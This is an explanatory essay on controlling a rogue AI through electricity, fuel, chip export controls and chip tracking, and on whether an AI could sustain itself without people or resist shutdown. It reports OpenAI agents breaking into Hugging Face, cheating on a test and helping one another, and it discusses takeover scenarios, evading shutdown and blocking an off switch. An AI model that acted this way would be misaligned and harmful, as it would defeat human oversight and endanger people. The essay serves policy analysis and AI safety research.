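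The reader's explanation fits the evidence about motive better than a general desire for power does. But it isn't very reassuring, because the agents broke into another company even though their aims were narrow, as Omohundro expected of a robot that only wanted to play chess. The evidence doesn't show that they tried to survive beyond the test or sought resources they had no use for in it. Cotra's forecast depends on future agents having larger and longer-lasting aims than these.

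There are good reasons to be cautious about all these conclusions. The records were so long that Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues had to give most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also supplied about 5% of the agents. Wijk told reporters that its analysis was "very credulous" towards the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. An analysis that accepts the agents' own explanations could make their motives look more reasonable, and their teamwork more impressive, than they were. The agents' written reasoning may also leave out some of what caused their actions.

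OpenAI also kept the investigation from covering how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. An obvious experiment would be to give the same agents only solvable problems, or tell them truthfully how OpenAI would score their answers, and see whether they still cheated and helped one another. But about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not test it.

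## What does an AI system consume, and what would withholding it do?

An AI system can act on the goals it gets from training only while it is running, and it needs computing to run. Each of the OpenAI agents that took part in the Hugging Face break-in had a limited allowance of computing. Withholding computing would stop such an agent, just as Butler's stoker could stop his engine by withholding fuel. How well this works depends on how long the machine can do without the supply and whether it can get more from someone else.

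### What a data centre runs on

Different people control the inputs of a large AI system. Withholding some inputs would stop the system much sooner than withholding others, and the timing also varies a good deal from site to site.

| Input | Who controls it | How soon its loss stops the machine | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The utility and grid operator, or the site's owner if it has its own power station | Within a second or so without backup | Batteries for some minutes, then generators |
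| Backup fuel | Fuel suppliers and the site's operator | When the tanks run dry, commonly after a day or two | Deliveries by road, a gas pipeline, the grid |
| Cooling | The site's operator, and often a water company | Usually within minutes at full load | Spare pumps and chillers, or a lighter load |
| Chips | A few designers and manufacturers, and governments that license exports | Years, because the chips already installed keep working | Older, rented, smuggled or rival chips |
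| Spare parts | Equipment makers and the site's operator | Weeks to years, as failures add up | Stocks on site, parts from idle machines |
| Network links | Telecoms companies and the site's operator | Does not stop a model inside one building, but isolates it at once | Other cables, mobile or satellite links |
| Staff | The operator and its contractors | Days to months, until a serious fault goes unrepaired | Other workers, some automation |
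| Money | Customers, investors and banks | Weeks or months, when suppliers stop giving credit | Other customers, theft |

Data centre operators protect themselves best against the losses that would stop them fastest. A computer without power stops almost at once, so data centres install batteries and generators. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

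Some sites will not need the grid. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks more than 350 announced projects of over 100 megawatts (MW) each, and developers of the largest plan to build and run their own off-grid power supplies. American law now also encourages this. According to Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, an act signed on 3 December 2026 will require new data centres to plan either to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or to build their own power sources. A utility can't cut off power to an off-grid site, but if the site burns piped gas, the pipeline operator can cut off its fuel.

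Cooling is nearly as urgent as electricity, though it gets less attention. Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a site whose computers draw 900 MW must remove about 900 MW of heat. If the cooling pumps stop, the chips slow down and then switch off to avoid damage.

Cutting the network links would leave the machine running but take away most of what it could do to anyone outside. For an AI agent that works entirely through the internet, this might be almost as effective as cutting the power. However, Colgan and colleagues point out that blocking every path means reaching many private companies, and that missing one path is a problem.

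### Six million litres a day

Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, ranks it second, behind Amazon's site at New Carlisle. It estimates that Colossus 2's computing hardware can draw about 946 MW, somewhat more than the city of San Diego draws on average. At that power, the hardware uses about 22.7 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day (946,000 kilowatts × 24 hours).

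Suppose the site had to make this electricity from diesel. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kWh of energy, and a large generator turns a little over a third of that into electricity, so each kWh generated takes about 0.27 litres. Colossus 2 would burn about 6 million litres a day. If a road tanker carries 35,000 litres, that is about 175 tankers a day, or one every eight minutes.

The true figure could be somewhat lower or higher. The 946 MW leaves out cooling and other overheads, for which Epoch AI adds 40% at sites like this one. But Epoch AI's *Data centers* notes that such sites typically average only 60 to 80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Together these corrections give 5 to 7 million litres. The same page gives a higher estimate of 1,246 MW for Colossus 2, which would make it the largest known site and raise the range to between 7 and 9 million litres.

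Data centres commonly store enough fuel for a day or two. At Colossus 2, two days' supply would fill nearly five Olympic swimming pools. Nobody could run a machine this size on diesel for long in secret, or without the cooperation of refineries, hauliers and drivers.

A server with eight AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, about as much as three or four electric kettles. Generating the 240 kWh it uses each day takes about 65 litres of diesel, which a person could fetch from a petrol station in four jerrycans. One of the 175 tankers would run the server for almost a year and a half.

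The small server can hold a large model. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with 500 billion weights would fit, since it takes up 500 gigabytes at one byte per weight.

Controlling fuel can therefore tightly constrain a very large system but would do little to constrain a small one. A system confined to one server could still run only a few dozen conversations or tasks at a time, and it couldn't train a successor. But anyone trying to cut off its fuel would have to find it first, and its fuel consumption wouldn't reveal it.

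### Why chips look easier to control than software

Withholding new chips would take longer to have an effect than withholding anything else in the table. If every chip factory closed tomorrow, the computers already installed would run for years, until enough of them wore out. Governments have still put more effort into controlling chips than into controlling any other input, because chips determine who can build a powerful system in the first place.

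Developers need data, algorithms and computing to make a model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why computing is easier to control than the other two. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, as is the finished model, but chips are physical objects, so their owner can keep other people from using them. Large collections of chips are detectable because they need big buildings and a great deal of power. Computing is also easy to measure, and only a handful of firms can design the best chips, manufacture them, or build the lithography machines that print their circuits.

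All of this holds well for the largest sites. Epoch AI finds them from satellite images, permits and company announcements, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible outside. It thinks about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it says sites under 100 MW are harder to find, and 100 MW is enough to power ten thousand of the eight-chip servers.

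Supply is concentrated among a few companies, but not permanently. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) describes a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that runs on the company's own Ascend chips and has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The site is evidence for both claims, since a leading Chinese company is far behind after years of American restrictions but still has the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s there.

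*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips with uranium, which became the main point of control over nuclear weapons. It proposes that governments monitor chip shipments, keep inventories and use chips that can report their location, to keep AI chips away from terrorists and small hostile states.

The comparison with nuclear material is useful for thinking about shipments, but not about quantities. Physics sets the minimum amount of fissile material that a bomb needs, so an inspector who knows that a country has less can conclude that it can't build one. AI has no such fixed minimum, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing that a given ability requires.

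### Who may buy the chips, and who may rent them

An export control forbids companies to send certain goods abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on AI chips. The controls are mainly meant to keep the best chips from China, not to stop a rogue AI, and they don't apply to an American company that runs its own model in Memphis. But they show how well a determined government can track chips and decide who uses them.

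US policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. The Trump administration never enforced it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which is one generation behind its Blackwell line, to approved Chinese customers. The Federal Register (2026) published the conditions the following month. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers had received, an independent laboratory had to check each shipment, and the buyer had to screen its own customers to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely.

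Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but that none had shipped. In July a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia has since stopped these sales. Estimating China's supply from the licences would therefore have overstated it by hundreds of thousands of chips.

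Smuggling causes errors in the other direction. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites a senator's office as saying that at least eight Chinese networks have each handled deals worth more than $100 million. If a chip and its share of a server cost roughly $40,000, a $100 million deal could supply about 2,500 chips. That is a tiny fraction of the number in Colossus 2, but it would be plenty to run an existing model.

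A company can use chips without possessing them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because many are available through the cloud. BIS guidance (May 2026) confirmed that a firm with a Chinese parent needed a licence to receive advanced chips wherever it was based, but a Chinese developer could still rent time on chips that somebody else owned in a country such as Malaysia.

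BIS tried to close this gap with a new rule on 16 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule requires a licence to export chips for any data centre, anywhere, that will give large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary saw a higher than normal risk of diversion in these five countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

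BIS measures "large amounts" in total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 TPP. The rule applies above 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. This limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so the rule still covers a customer who rents 700 H100s in each of ten connected buildings.

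A limit of this kind could also matter for a rogue AI, since renting would be the easiest way for it to get more computing power. But the cloud company would have trouble knowing who its customer is. Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent creates new credentials for itself under the verified account of the firm that deployed it, so the cloud company would see a respectable client paying its bills. A limit of 750 chips would also allow more than 90 servers with eight chips each, so an AI system could spread a long way before reaching it.

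### Finding out where a chip is

Somebody has to check that chips go where their licences require. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make the Commerce Department require a way to check. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspections of the building, a statement by the company, and "ping" signals from the chip.

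A ping can check a chip's location by timing its reply. A trusted computer in Singapore sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the answer arrives within four thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away and can't be in Shanghai. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away. To make it seem nearer, a smuggler would have to extract the key and leave a device in Singapore that answered for the chip.

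The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could of course do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but its later conduct supports it. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install its own tracking tool if they are outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

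According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a program on each server collects readings and sends them to Nvidia, and on newer chips it can also prove cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has not said what will happen to companies that don't comply. This is a small part of the world's supply, since Colossus 2 alone has the computing power of nearly 1.5 million H100s. The tool also relies on the customer to keep it running. If a server stops reporting, it may have been smuggled elsewhere or may just be under repair, and someone has to check in person.

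Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal experience, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill passed in committee mentions only "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. The objection seems right. The bill would also let the Commerce Department choose between audits and other methods, and give it up to a year to impose any of them.

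In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two others to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote use. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking tools, and firms such as the Dutch company ASML would need American permission even to service restricted machines they had already sold.

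Even with a perfect tracking system, the authorities would know only where a chip is, not what it is computing. To withhold chips from a system already running on them, someone would have to be able to disable them remotely. Sastry and colleagues discuss such "remote enforcement", along with hardware that would let several parties veto a risky training run. They warn that controls on computing can threaten privacy and concentrate power, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. This is a reasonable protection for ordinary users, but it also leaves uncontrolled the kind of hardware a small rogue system could run on.

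### A limit that weakens every year

Some rules set a threshold for the total computing used to train a model. One of them, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to export the weights of an unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications), as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains. BIS formally withdrew the rule in November 2026.

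Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations to gain some dangerous ability, and better algorithms cut that requirement to a third each year, a common estimate for language models. After t years the ability takes 10^26 / 3^t operations, which is 3.3 × 10^25 for one year, 1.1 × 10^25 for two, and 3.7 × 10^24 for three. After three years, a developer could produce the dangerous model while using less than 4% of the limit.

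The number of chips needed falls just as fast. In a real training run, an H100 might run at 40% of its top speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A Chinese company can rent at most 750 of them abroad without triggering the November rule. At that speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to do 10^26 operations, but less than five months to do 3.7 × 10^24. Colossus 2 could do 10^26 in about two days, and the Huawei site at Horinger could do it in about a month if its chips were equally efficient.

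The government could lower the limit every year to keep up. By the sixth year, the limit would have to be about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, which a single eight-chip server could perform in about sixteen months. The government would then have to watch an enormous number of universities, hospitals and small firms, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

This calculation assumes that algorithms will keep improving at the same rate and help small training runs as much as large ones, and neither is certain. Sastry and colleagues list progress in algorithms and hardware among the problems for their approach, along with specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little computing. A fixed limit is still useful for choosing which models to test first, because the most capable new models generally take more computing than the old ones. It can also give people a few years to prepare for an ability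 before that ability takes little computing to produce, but it can't prevent people from producing it permanently.

Limits on training also do little about a model that already exists. Training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text in the training data, and producing a new fragment takes about two per weight. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 33 trillion fragments therefore takes about 10^26 operations, while using it to write one fragment takes about 10^12.

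On one eight-chip server, the training would take about a thousand years. Even at a tenth of its top speed, the same server could run the finished model and write about 800 fragments, or several hundred words, a second. Some models reason at length before they answer and so need more computing for each task, but the gap between the computing needed for training and for running is so wide that this hardly matters for a single copy.

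Colgan and colleagues conclude that the sites able to run a system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those able to produce it. Withholding chips can therefore keep a system from training a better successor or running in millions of copies, but only if nobody has already copied the weights to hardware that the authorities don't know about. So Hendrycks and colleagues want states to protect the weights of the most advanced models as well as the chips. A thief could carry the weights of the 500-billion-weight model on a 500-gigabyte drive.

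## Could a machine keep itself running without people?

A stolen model on a hidden server still depends on people to generate its electricity and make its spare parts. Eliezer Yudkowsky has said that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. In a reply for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger argues that killing everyone would be suicidal for an AI system because it needs people to keep it running.

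He argues that data centres get their electricity from a grid, and that people run the power stations and replace the parts that break. AI chips last about five to seven years by his figure, and making new ones depends on a few companies in different countries. Much of what their engineers know comes from apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

An AI system might work out how to do all this by itself, but Heninger argues that it couldn't be sure of its skills without practice, and its survival would depend on them. Robots with hands as good as ours would reduce this risk but not remove it, since most people have such hands and very few could repair a turbine.

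The system could practise first, but people would probably notice, because a chip factory is much harder to hide than a deceptive plan. It could also force or persuade skilled workers to keep working until it had learned their jobs. That would require the cooperation of a great many people across the world, which Heninger thinks is much harder to get than help from a few people it had picked.

The argument assumes that the system has long-term goals and so needs to survive. A system without such goals might have no reason to keep itself running, but it would also have less reason to kill everyone. Heninger grants that some people commit murder-suicide and that a machine could do something similar.

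This is a good argument that a careful machine would not suddenly massacre people, but it is less reassuring about a careless one. A reader discussing Heninger's article on LessWrong, where it is titled *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" means transformative AI), imagines a system that seizes computers, communications and power supplies without thinking ahead. It does enormous damage and later needs a repair that nobody is left to make. A capable system can act on a mistake, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face because they were wrong about how OpenAI would score their test.

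Something able to kill everyone at once could still depend on people, because running an economy takes far more physical work than destroying one. Another reader's objection that anything with that ability must already have secured its independence is therefore mistaken.

### How long the electricity would last

The most urgent problem for a machine without people would be power. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, Una, an engineer who has spent many months in power-station control rooms, answers a reader's question about a horror film. Una estimates how long each kind of station would run if its staff vanished, and how long if some operators stayed but supplies were short.

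| Power station | With nobody at the controls | With operators but few or no deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | 45 to 60 days, or over six months at reduced output |
| Gas | One to three days at most | Not long, because few stations store gas |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Perhaps a year or more |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part fails |

Coal stations would fail early without people because an operator has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours and bulldozers have to push coal onto the conveyor. The grid would fail before its most reliable stations did, since each station that shuts down puts more strain on the others. In August 2003, a fairly minor series of events cut off more than 265 power plants in North America within hours, even with people working to contain it. Una guesses that most of the United States and Canada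 would be without power within a day.

National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also says fossil-fuel stations would last 24 hours or less, but that a small local grid with solar panels, batteries and automatic controls could run for days, weeks or possibly years. Una's estimate also dates from when coal supplied about half of America's electricity. Coal now supplies less than a fifth, so parts of the grid may fail in a different order.

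These estimates assume nobody is in the control rooms, but an AI system that had broken into the control software could do part of the operators' work. It could respond to alarms, disconnect whole cities and split the grid into separate islands. Some people therefore reply to arguments like Heninger's that a system wouldn't need a working economy on the day people disappear. They say it would only need to be confident enough that it could build one later, and that it could run on stockpiles until then, since people would no longer be using them.

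Una's figures partly support this reply. A coal station with four equal generating units and enough coal to run them all for 50 days could instead run one for 200 days and keep three as spares. But something still has to drive the bulldozer, and refuelling a nuclear reactor takes many specialists. A machine that controlled the switches could keep itself running for months rather than days, as long as nothing important broke that software couldn't fix.

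### Salvaged solar panels

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, commented under Heninger's article that Heninger never considered the problem from the AI's side. Byrnes thought Heninger would have noticed "obvious partial mitigations" if he had imagined being the AI and wanting to solve these problems.

Elsewhere, Byrnes imagines that everyone has died, leaving one AI system as clever as John von Neumann. It runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and operates two robots remotely. The robots collect chips and solar panels from nearby houses, and each chip connected to a panel can run another copy of the AI. The robots also repair each other and build more robots from scrap. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and robots that students built for about $20,000 can already cook a meal when a person operates them. One critic answered that power generators would break down within weeks, but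 conceded that an AI with its own panels could rebuild industry, slowly and painfully.

Solar panels could supply enough electricity. An eight-chip server uses about 240 kilowatt-hours a day, and a 400-watt panel in a fairly sunny place produces about 1.7 kilowatt-hours a day. The server would therefore need around 140 panels, perhaps as many as fit on the roofs of eight or ten houses. It would also need as much battery capacity as two or three electric cars to run through the night, and more panels and batteries in winter.

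The robots are a bigger problem. The plan depends on how many working robots each robot can build or restore before it wears out. The robots would keep multiplying only if that number were above one, as with the neutrons in Turing's atomic pile. Critics suspect that each generation would be clumsier than the last, and that the building work would wear out the builders. Nobody has measured the number for robots made of scrap, but it is probably well below one today, because no existing robot can build another from salvaged parts.

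### How long the chips would last

Heninger's figure of five to seven years for the life of a chip may be too short for a machine that couldn't replace its chips. Companies often retire chips that still work, because newer ones do more for the same electricity. Records of actual faults give a better idea of how quickly a stock of chips would shrink.

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,400 chips, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the causes of every unexpected interruption over 54 days of training. Faulty chips caused 148 interruptions, and faults in the chips' memory caused another 72. Those 220 faults equal 1.34% of the number of chips, or about 9% a year. If every fault destroyed a chip and nobody replaced any, about 62% of the chips would be left after five years (0.91^5).

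Newer records from Meta give a wider range. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers when training on about 32,000 chips. Chips and their memory caused 30% of these. With eight chips per server, that is a loss of about 3% of the chips a year, which would leave 85% after five years. But the paper also reports a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 chips, nearly three times the rate per chip. If chips and their memory caused the same share of these failures, the yearly loss would again be about 9%.

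All these figures count interruptions, and many faults don't destroy anything. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted calculations to seven servers, and restarting a server usually cleared faults in its operating system. An owner who couldn't buy new chips would also keep slightly faulty ones and run them slower and cooler to make them last.

The losses would be worse because old chips probably fail more often than new ones, and a data centre also needs working pumps, switches and power supplies. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days of Llama 3 training. Software dealt with the other interruptions, but while it can move work away from a broken server, it can't repair it.

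Even so, a large stock of chips would shrink over decades rather than run out after seven years. That matters because restarting chip production could take a long time. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories working, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. If an AI took twenty years to restart production, it would have about 15% of its chips left if it lost 9% a year, and about half if it lost 3% a year.

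Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, argues that an AI might already have this knowledge or acquire it quickly, because companies would profit from training AI systems to do the Taiwanese workers' jobs, and a sufficiently general system could learn from textbooks and its own failures. Byrnes adds that an AI could choose a simpler way to make chips. Electron beams can draw very fine circuits with much simpler machines than today's factories use. This method is too slow to be profitable, but that might not matter to an AI with no competitors.

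These replies weaken Heninger's point about know-how, because a system with decades to experiment could keep trying after many failures. But they all depend on the system having hands good enough to do the experiments.

### Robots in 2026

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin argues that an AI would need robots to rule a world without people. The robots would have to maintain themselves and everything else the AI used. Without such robots, he says, an AI could kill everybody and itself, or rule over living people.

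He describes how an AI might get them. The AI would take over one country, govern through human puppets and have robots build more robots, which he thinks might take about a year. Chip factories are the main difficulty. The robot economy would have to become about as large as the world economy, and if other countries noticed it, they could attack before it was finished. A year seems far too short, given how long people take to build a single chip factory even with experienced suppliers.

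Some writers expect an AI to avoid the problem by using nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that build copies of themselves from common materials. These could be much easier to hide than factories, but nobody has built any. Cotra takes the possibility seriously, while Lee thinks developing them could take decades of research.

Ordinary robots are far from self-sufficient. Cotra understands that manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but she says the robots are not very useful yet. She suspects their software is the main reason. Lee puts more emphasis on their bodies. A robot can dance quite easily, but it struggles to pick up something fragile, which takes exactly the right amount of force. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals when cut.

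Reliability matters as much as dexterity. A person can work for decades, but a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth buying. Six years ago, Lee saw box-shaped delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Their maker has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, perhaps because of maintenance costs.

Lee says a simple robot fixed to a factory floor can often do 90% of a task more cheaply than a humanoid, while a person brings it parts and repairs it. This makes business sense, and it keeps people necessary. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. If the number is 30 million and machines take over 99% of their work, the remaining 1% would still require 300,000 people. Lee adds that they would have to be in the right places, since a worker in Taiwan can't do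 repairs at a mine in Chile.

Cotra asks whether doubling robot production every year would settle the matter. If manufacturers made 10,000 robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made ten million after about ten years and 100 million after a little over thirteen. Lee accepts that production can follow a predictable curve once a good design exists. But he doesn't think one exists, and he expects ten to twenty years to pass between a working prototype and at least 100 million affordable robots.

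Their forecasts therefore differ widely. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient population of AI systems might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

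Cotra's standard requires AI systems to be able to go on multiplying indefinitely after every person has died. They would have to mine quartz, make chips from it, build new power stations and eventually find substitutes for materials that ran short. A system could keep itself running for years without meeting that standard. Her forecast depends on business decisions as well as on what AI can do, because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate quickly once they can.

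Lee's doubts about robot bodies are stronger than general doubts about AI. Progress in software has repeatedly surprised sceptics, and Cotra recalls Lee saying that software good enough for self-sufficiency might arrive within ten years. But factories, mines and repairs still take time, and delivery robots and driverless taxis took years to spread after they worked. Lee and Cotra would both change their minds if robot hands, prices and repair costs changed faster or more slowly than they expect.

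### The RAND study

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, led a study that reached a similar condition from a different starting point. As he explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, his team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

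They examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. They couldn't rule out extinction through disease or through industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, though they thought each would be immensely hard to bring about and couldn't happen by accident.

Vermeer's team judged that an AI could cause human extinction only if it met four conditions. It would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to "survive and operate without human maintainers", as a summary by The Sociable puts it.

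Their reason for the last condition differs from Heninger's. Some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to keep acting against them after society had begun to collapse. It would need power and working machines for as long as that took, but existing solar panels and chips might last long enough, so it wouldn't necessarily have to make new chips. Reaching scattered survivors without people to do the physical work would be harder.

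A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that an AI that had already taken control of people wouldn't have to hurry, because it could order them to maintain it for as long as it liked. The AI would still have to meet RAND's condition in the end, but people could spend generations helping it do so.

### Paying people to do the work

A system that kept people alive could do without robots. It might earn money through remote work or fraud and use it to rent servers. At $2.50 per chip per hour, renting eight chips for a year costs about $175,000, which one or two well-paid programmers could earn. The cloud company would handle electricity and repairs, and the system would benefit if people and their economy survived. One reader of Heninger's article expects that even an AI bent on expansion would use the fewest resources by keeping some people around, possibly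 for generations.

Cotra makes a similar point on a much larger scale. She thinks AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical jobs. In her conversation with Lee, she describes workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them. They wouldn't need to be experts, because the AI would supply the knowledge. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

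The number of workers matters because a small group is easier to bribe or threaten. Cotra worries most about the time when an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, since a few willing helpers could then be enough. Today it would need tens of millions, and it couldn't win over each of them separately.

A machine might not have to keep itself running without people, because most of the people who do that work already do it for wages. Someone who repairs a transformer rarely knows which customers use the electricity. Butler thought machines would treat us kindly as long as they needed us, and a machine that pays people to keep it running does need us. Its suppliers could stop it by refusing to serve it, but first they would have to find out who their customer was, and then enough of them would have to give up the money.

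## Would a goal-directed machine try to avoid being switched off?

Suppliers who agreed to cut off a machine could still fail if the machine acted to stop them. Alan Turing mentioned cutting the power in *Can digital computers think?*, a radio talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. He said that machines might come to think more intelligently than people. People would feel greatly humbled as a species, he said, even if they could keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He did not say whether turning off the power would work. In another talk from about the same time, he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

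An off switch could fail even if the machine never resisted. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that when a machine handles information faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In the same way, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the brakes work. Wiener's example was an automatic bottle factory that makes as many bottles as it can. Its owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

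Better monitoring could give the factory owner the information he lacks. A machine with a reason to keep running would be harder to deal with, because it might interfere with the monitoring or the switch.

### Fetching the coffee

Stuart Russell argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes him as saying that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose a robot's only goal is to bring its owner a cup of coffee, and there is a one in ten chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it blocks the switch, its chance of success rises from 90% to 100%. The robot doesn't need a fear of death or a built-in survival instinct, because staying on is an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps it achieve another goal.

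The argument applies only if the robot knows it has a switch, understands what the switch does and can do something about it. Blocking the switch must also help the robot's task more than it hinders it. If blocking it made the robot miss the café's closing time in 15% of cases, the robot would do better to leave the switch alone. This robot's reason to stay on also ends once it has delivered the coffee, whereas a robot with the standing goal of keeping its owner supplied with coffee would always have a reason to stay on.

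The coffee argument also assumes that nothing else matters to the robot. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a machine may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on could help with one of them and still be the wrong choice overall. He adds that a catastrophe would ruin many goals, so if staying on would cause one, a machine that cared even partly about human welfare would have a strong reason not to. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the argument as a proof, but it gives little reassurance about a machine that resists over something small or doesn't believe its plan is dangerous.

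### A machine that is unsure what people want

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether a machine could have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot tries to do whatever is worth most to a particular person, but it isn't sure how much the action it is considering is worth to her. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

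Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. If the person knows whether the action is good for her, she will allow it if it is and stop it if it isn't.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
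| Let the person decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

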